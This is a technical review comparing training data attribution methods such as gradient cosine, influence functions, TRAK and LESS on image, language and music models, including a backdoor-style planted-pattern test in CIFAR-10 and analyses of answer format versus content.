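In the planted-shortcut test of Yolcu and colleagues, output-gradient similarity retrieved a marked training image for half of the CIFAR-10 queries. The influence function, which had been best at finding wrong labels, did not retrieve a marked image for any query, on either CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits. Picking images at random would have succeeded 3% of the time. There were only 72 CIFAR-10 queries, but the contrast with the poisoning test is still too large to dismiss.

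Favouring long gradients helps a score in one of the two tests and hurts it in the other. A randomly changed label follows no rule, so the network fits it late or not at all, and the gradient stays long. A mark that always goes with the same class is easy to learn, so marked images soon have a low loss and a short gradient, and a score that favours long gradients ranks them low.

Tailor and colleagues found the same contrast with images that were both marked and mislabeled. They put a small black-and-white pattern, different for each class, in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave these images the label of the next class, so a marked cat was labeled "deer". The network learned this rule almost perfectly. For each of 100 marked test images, the researchers counted how many of the 50 responsible training images were in a method's top 50.

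| Method | Share of the responsible images found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 |
| TRAK | 0.009 |
| Influence function (approximate) | 0.058 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.985 |
| Their method based on lost information | 1.000 |

Random choice found 1.1% of the responsible images. Picking 50 of all 50,000 images at random would find only 0.1%, while picking 50 of the 5,000 images in a single class would find about 1%, so the choice seems to have been restricted to one class here too. If so, the feature cosine had the hard task of finding the marked images among thousands with the same label, and it succeeded. TRAK, which predicts the behavior of retrained networks well, did no better than chance.

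This does not make the feature cosine a measure of counterfactual influence. When 50 marked images teach the same rule, removing all of them would remove the backdoor, but removing any one would probably change nothing. A low score for each image may therefore correctly predict the effect of removing it alone. The test, however, is whether a method finds the group that caused the behaviour, and methods that add up individual effects can miss such a group entirely.

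### Near-duplicates

If a test image has a near-copy in the training set, the training image that most resembles it should also be the one that most influences the model's prediction for it. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found 286 such copies of CIFAR-10 test images. They used a network's features to find each test image's nearest training image, then inspected the pairs by hand, starting with the closest. None was an exact copy. Most came from the same original photograph with a change in colour, position or scale, and the rest were different but very similar pictures.

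A ResNet-110 made no errors on the 286 test images with a copy in the training set, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler take this as a sign of memorisation. If these images are of average difficulty, the copies changed the predicted class for only about 15 of them, the number the network would have misclassified at its usual error rate. It would probably have classified the other 270 or so correctly anyway, though perhaps with less confidence.

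These pairs would make a good test of the gradient cosine. If the copy has the right label, its gradient should point in almost the same direction as the query's, and the copy should rank first. Retraining without the copies would then show for which queries the best match was also important. The best match might still be unimportant, for instance if the training set contains a second copy.

Near-duplicates cannot explain why gradient cosine scored 99% on the identical class test. Hanawa and colleagues searched a tenth of the training images, so only about 14 of their 5,000 queries would have had a near-duplicate among them.

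### Is resemblance enough?

Park and colleagues argue that an attribution method is useful only to the extent that it predicts how a model would behave if trained on different data. They consider inspecting the top images by eye a sanity check at best, because it is subjective and visual similarity does not fully capture influence. By their standard, someone would have to retrain the model to show that the matches found by gradient cosine had influenced it.

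Hanawa and colleagues, by contrast, wanted explanations by analogy. A statement such as "the network treats this photograph like that one" is about the finished network, so no retraining experiment can refute it. Retraining also has weaknesses as a universal standard. It describes the training procedure averaged over random starts, while a user is usually working with one particular network. For most single images, the effect is also too small to distinguish from noise.

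The defence works only for those who claim resemblance and not influence. Bacha and George rely on the similarity tests, but they define an attribution score as quantifying a training point's influence on a prediction. Those tests do not measure influence, and the retraining results give little reason to assume that a high cosine implies it.

Finding similar training examples can still be a useful step towards correcting a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a developer traces an output to concepts inside the model, looks up similar training data and then corrects the behaviour by strengthening or weakening a concept, without retraining. The similar examples help the developer guess what went wrong, and the developer tests that guess by making the correction.

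## What gradient cosines pick out in language and music models

An image classifier makes one prediction per photograph, while a language model makes one for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each prediction is still a classification, where the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary and the label is the token that comes next. A document of 240 tokens therefore has 240 labels, and no single label classifies the whole document the way "cat" classifies a photograph.

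### A gradient with many labels

The loss on a document is usually the average of its token losses, so its gradient is the average of the token gradients. For a document $d$ with $T$ tokens,

$$g(d) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, split each $g_t$ into a confidence factor and a remainder:

$$g_t = (1-p_t)\,v_t$$

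Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and $v_t$ is the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$. TRAK uses the same relation for whole examples. With respect to the scores, the gradient of the negative log-odds is $q - e_y$ from the final-layer derivation. It does not shrink to zero as $p_t$ approaches 1.

The factor $1-p_t$ cancels in the cosine for a single prediction, but not for a document with several. If $g$ is the query's gradient,

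$$\cos(g, g(d)) = \frac{\sum_t (1-p_t)\; g\cdot v_t}{\lVert g\rVert\;\big\lVert \sum_t (1-p_t)\, v_t\big\rVert}$$

Normalizing a document's gradient cancels only a factor common to all its tokens. Suppose a document has two tokens. The first expresses the fact behind the query, and the model has learned it so well that $p = 0.99$. The second is filler, with $p = 0.5$. Let their log-odds gradients be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query's gradient point along (1, 0). The document's cross-entropy gradient then points along (0.01, 0.50), and its cosine with the query is 0.02. Without the confidence factors, it points along (1, 1), and the cosine is 0.71. So the better the model has learned the fact, the less the token that taught it contributes to the cosine.

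Document length also affects the scores. If 100 token gradients are perpendicular and each has norm 1, their sum has norm 10 and their average has norm 0.1. Summing the losses therefore makes the dot product favour long documents, while averaging them makes it favour short ones. The cosine is the same either way, but it still depends on length. If only one of $T$ such gradients matches the query, even a perfect match gives a cosine of just $1/\sqrt T$, or about 0.06 for 240 tokens.

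### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so that only the fine-tuning documents could have taught them. In one task, each invented function always returns the same invented value. Several documents describe each function in different styles, and the query, such as "The output of f2(67) is", uses a wording that none of them uses. A second version adds one distractor per document, which copies the query's wording and ends in the right value but is about a different function. In another task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one of two queues, for example by whether a suitcase has a red strap.

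If $N$ documents teach a fact, the measure is the share of those documents that are among the $N$ highest-scoring. The table gives averages over training sets of different sizes, with 50 facts in each. Random ranking would score 0.01 or 0.02. BM25 is a standard word-matching formula that doesn't use the model.

| Task | Gradient cosine, cross-entropy | Gradient cosine, log-odds | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
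| Functions | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Routing rules | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The query has a single answer token, so the choice of loss cannot change the direction of its gradient. The jump from 0.08 to 0.99 therefore comes entirely from reweighting the tokens inside the training documents. Yu and colleagues also looked at which tokens scored highest by gradient dot product. With cross-entropy, the answer token was roughly as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as elsewhere in the document, or rarer. With log-odds, it was 5 to 11 times as common.

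Document length probably explains much of the trouble with distractors, which have about 12 tokens each, while real documents have about 240. Averaging divides the contribution of one relevant token by the number of tokens, which puts the real document at a 20-fold disadvantage. The cosine divides it by roughly the square root of that number, which reduces the disadvantage to about 4.5-fold, and a plain sum does not divide it at all. The results with log-odds gradients follow this order, with scores of 0.05 for the averaged dot product, 0.44 for the cosine and 0.85 for the summed dot product. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised the dot product's result to 0.99. Yu and colleagues did not compute token scores for the cosine, so they could not try this method with it.

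The task was easy for BM25 because each function's name appears only in the documents about it. Still, its result shows that the ordinary gradient cosine missed a connection that was explicit in the text.

They also retrained a smaller model after removing training examples, though again without testing the cosine. Removing the 11,522 examples that the gradient dot product ranked highest for 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by 7 percentage points with cross-entropy and 22 with log-odds. Removing every example that annotators had marked as stating the facts lowered it by 9 points. Most of the examples that affected accuracy did not state the facts. According to Yu and colleagues, the model learned from some of the top-ranked examples what answers to a given kind of question look like, and removing the top-ranked examples also hurt it on other facts of the same kind.

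### Answer format against task

If gradients depend on what answers look like, they may match examples by form more than by subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* tests this by varying form and subject independently. Ordinary benchmarks can't separate them because certain subjects tend to come in certain forms. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, tend to be multiple-choice.

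The researchers took questions from five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science, and predicting the output of code. They rewrote each benchmark for seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

| Format class | Answer formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False; Yes/No |
| Choice among four options | A–D; 1–4; W–Z; a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a notation for data |

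This gave 35 datasets. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone for 64 examples from each dataset. To compare two datasets, they averaged the gradient cosines over all pairs of examples from the two.

Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, which lowers their average cosine with everything. The researchers correct for this by dividing by the datasets' internal agreement. Let $c_A$ be the average cosine between different examples within dataset $A$, and $c_{AB}$ the average between $A$ and $B$. The corrected cosine is

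$$\frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

If $c_A$ is 0.25, $c_B$ is 0.16 and $c_{AB}$ is 0.08, the corrected value is 0.4. The correction recovers the cosine between the two datasets' signals when each gradient is a signal common to its dataset plus independent noise. Individual pairs of examples can be much less aligned than that.

Averaged over eight models from four families, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same answer format and near 0.0 for the same benchmark in different format classes. The 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither benchmark nor answer format had a mean of −0.001 and a maximum of 0.03, so sharing only the questions made almost no difference. The same order held from the earliest pretraining checkpoints to the finished chat models, and for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

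*Form Over Content* shows that a common task is not enough to align gradients when the formats differ. But the benchmark still matters a good deal when the format is fixed. A dataset has a corrected cosine of 1 with itself by construction, and changing the benchmark while keeping the format lowers this to about 0.4. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that format governs gradient similarity and task does not.

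### What LESS selected

LESS chooses fine-tuning data by comparing the gradients of candidate examples with those of a few examples from a target task, and keeps the 5% with the highest combined cosines. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who developed LESS, interpret the result in the opposite way. They write, in a passage that *Form Over Content* quotes, that the method "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that exemplifies the reasoning skills the target task requires.

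*Form Over Content* checked this reading against the selections that the LESS team released, which contain 13,533 examples for each target from a pool of about 270,000. The pool contained nothing from the target benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning problems, examples with worked-out reasoning were 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, which has short answers, examples with short answers were 1.9 times as common.

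LESS selected letter answers for MMLU at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but that share is just 0.9%, so they make up only about 3% of the selection. The drop in long answers affects far more examples. Long answers make up 68% of the pool, and LESS selected them at a fifth of that rate, so they should be about 14% of the selection. Selecting for short answers of any kind could produce much of this pattern.

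Length cannot explain the controlled experiment as easily, because "True" and "B" are both very short and their gradients still did not align. The rule-based program that labelled the formats disagreed with a person on 3 of 30 examples, and counting worked-out reasoning differently reduces the BBH figure from 2.4 to 1.7.

The two readings are compatible, since examples in the right format may also exercise the right skill. The researchers acknowledge that training on such examples often raises benchmark scores, and they dispute only the explanation for LESS's gains. They also note that they tested only five English question-answering benchmarks, with JSON as the only structured format, and that they chose the grouping into classes themselves.

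### Is format the new class?

Answer format and class label are both properties of what the model has to output, and gradients align when examples match on them. The residual may explain why. Suppose the right answer is always a letter from A to D, but the model gives 60% of its probability to "The", the start of an ordinary sentence, and 10% to each letter.

| Pair of examples | Model expects a sentence | Model expects a letter |
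|---|---|---|
| Same correct letter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different correct letters | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Average over random pairs | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The table gives residual cosines. In the first case, all the examples share a correction that makes "The" less likely and letters more likely, so even examples with different answers align. In the second case, the model already predicts a letter and gives each one a probability of 25%. The examples no longer share a correction, and the average cosine is zero.

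The residual can therefore explain alignment by format as long as the model still gives other formats substantial probability. It explains less if a fully trained chat model, shown four lettered options, is already nearly certain to answer with a letter. JSON is different because every answer starts with the same few tokens, so the examples share those labels, just as two photographs of cats share a label.

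The researchers' gradients exclude the embedding table, which turns each input token into a vector, and the unembedding table, which turns the last hidden layer into scores. They left these out so that answers with the same tokens would not look alike merely because they update the same rows. The unembedding table is the final linear layer, so leaving it out also removes the part of the gradient where the exact product formula holds.

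Excluding the output layer's gradient does not remove the label's influence. The earlier layers still receive the error $W^\top r$, which depends on the answer token, so two examples with the answer "B" tend to produce similar errors throughout those layers. *Form Over Content* claims that the exclusion stops shared vocabulary from driving the similarity, which is too strong.

Gradients for True/False aligned with those for Yes/No, and gradients for A–D with those for W–Z. Neither pair of formats has tokens in common, so this is better evidence that shared tokens don't explain the alignment. Fort and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-100, where gradients for images from different classes aligned better if the classes belonged to the same superclass. Perhaps the rows of $W$ for "A" and "W" are similar, which would make the errors similar too, but the language-model study did not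 measure this.

The analogy between question format and image class is imperfect because the format also changes the input. Relabelling a photograph leaves its features unchanged, so the label affects an image classifier's gradient only through the residual. Changing a question from True/False to multiple choice adds the answer options to the prompt, so the format can also align gradients through the activations. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

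### Where content shows

Gradient similarity can nevertheless find examples by their content. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a small text encoder to imitate the rankings of a language model's gradient cosines, and compared it with existing methods on two tasks. The first was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000, in two versions of the pool. The second was to find the training sentences that express a given fact, among 5,473 candidates. The toxicity columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. The last column gives the share of the correct sentences that were ranked in the top 50.

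| Method | Toxic examples, first pool | Toxic examples, second pool | Sentences expressing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 0.493 |
| General-purpose text encoder | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.279 |
| The model's hidden states | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.376 |
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.349 |

Both gradient methods beat word matching, text embeddings and hidden states in every column. On the fact task, hidden states did slightly better than LESS by another measure, the rank of the first correct sentence.

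Toxic exchanges may share a style as well as a subject, so the first task doesn't separate form from content. *Form Over Content* cites a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson that gives reason for this concern. The study selected harmless training examples whose gradients matched those of harmful ones, and the selected examples were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Format is less likely to explain the results of the fact task, since a general answer format can hardly single out the sentences about one fact.

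Kachler and colleagues also left out the gradients of the embedding table and the output layer, in their case because these were noisy and interfered with training the encoder.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares how twelve methods rank training documents, using seven fine-tuned language models and five datasets. The methods are based on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or word overlap. One test takes a query and two training documents, and checks whether one method's scores predict which document another method ranks higher. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and text embeddings, so gradients and embeddings largely rank documents differently. Agreement over the full ranking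 was weaker still, and was negligible between gradients and embeddings.

The researchers then read the five nearest neighbours of selected examples, in 60 comparisons, using raw gradients with the mean subtracted rather than cosines. For mathematics and code, the neighbours tended to share the structure of the answer. In one case, the gradient neighbours split the solution into subproblems, as the query did, but the hidden-state neighbours did not. Refusals of unsafe requests also appeared next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the two share only the fact that neither solves a task. Embeddings and hidden states produced that last pairing too, so it is not specific to gradients.

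This fits an emphasis on form, but the neighbours also had some similarity in meaning to the query. On a dataset of facts, their answers were often of the same type as the query's.

### A direction common to all outputs

Some training examples score high for nearly every query. In image classifiers, the main cause was long gradients, and dividing by their length greatly reduced the problem. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* tests whether long gradients also explain these high scores in music models. The researchers fine-tuned four music-generating models on 30,000 ten-second segments, generated 480 pieces with each, and scored every segment for every piece.

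Each score was split into the segment's average over all the pieces, an average over groups of pieces with similar scores, and a remainder specific to one piece. With the gradient cosine, the overall average accounted for between 11% and 40% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. The figures were almost identical with the dot product, so dividing by gradient length barely reduced the overall average's share.

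The reason is that gradients can share a direction as well as have unequal lengths. Let $g_1, \dots, g_M$ be the gradients of the $M$ generated pieces, and let $\bar u$ be their average after scaling each to length one. A training segment with gradient $g$ then has an average cosine of

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos(g, g_m) = \lVert \bar u\rVert\,\cos(g, \bar u)$$

So a segment whose gradient points along the common direction scores well on average, whatever its length. The length of $\bar u$ shows how closely the pieces' gradients align. It would be 1 if all 480 gradients were parallel and about 0.05 if they were all perpendicular to each other. The measured values were between 0.19 and 0.29.

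The study reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between a segment's average score and its alignment with the common direction, for both the cosine and the dot product. The researchers warn that this follows largely from the definition, as the formula above shows. The average score's correlation with gradient length is more informative. It was between −0.06 and 0.15 for these two scores, so long gradients do not explain which segments scored high everywhere.

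A likely reason is that the segments' gradients have similar lengths, which would also explain why the cosine and the dot product agreed so closely. Each gradient combines many audio tokens, so one badly predicted token affects its length less than a badly predicted label affects the length of an image's gradient.

The common part also had a small effect on the models. When the researchers removed the 3,000 segments with the highest average dot products and fine-tuned again, the likelihood of the generated pieces fell slightly more than after removing 3,000 random segments. They did not run this test with the cosine. To see what is particular to one piece, one can first subtract each segment's average score, as the study does.

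After that subtraction, the scores barely corresponded to genre. The researchers used them to sort the pieces into twelve clusters, which they compared with the twelve genres named in the prompts. With the gradient cosine, two pieces from the same cluster shared a genre 10% to 12% of the time, against 8% by chance. Clusters based on simple sound features matched genre only slightly better.

The residual argument gives no reason to expect a match with genre. In an image classifier the class is the target of the loss, whereas here the genre is a word in the prompt and the targets are the audio tokens that follow. The clusters also group generated pieces, not training segments. The closest counterpart to the identical class test would check whether the top-scoring training segment has the same genre as the generated piece, but the study does not report this.
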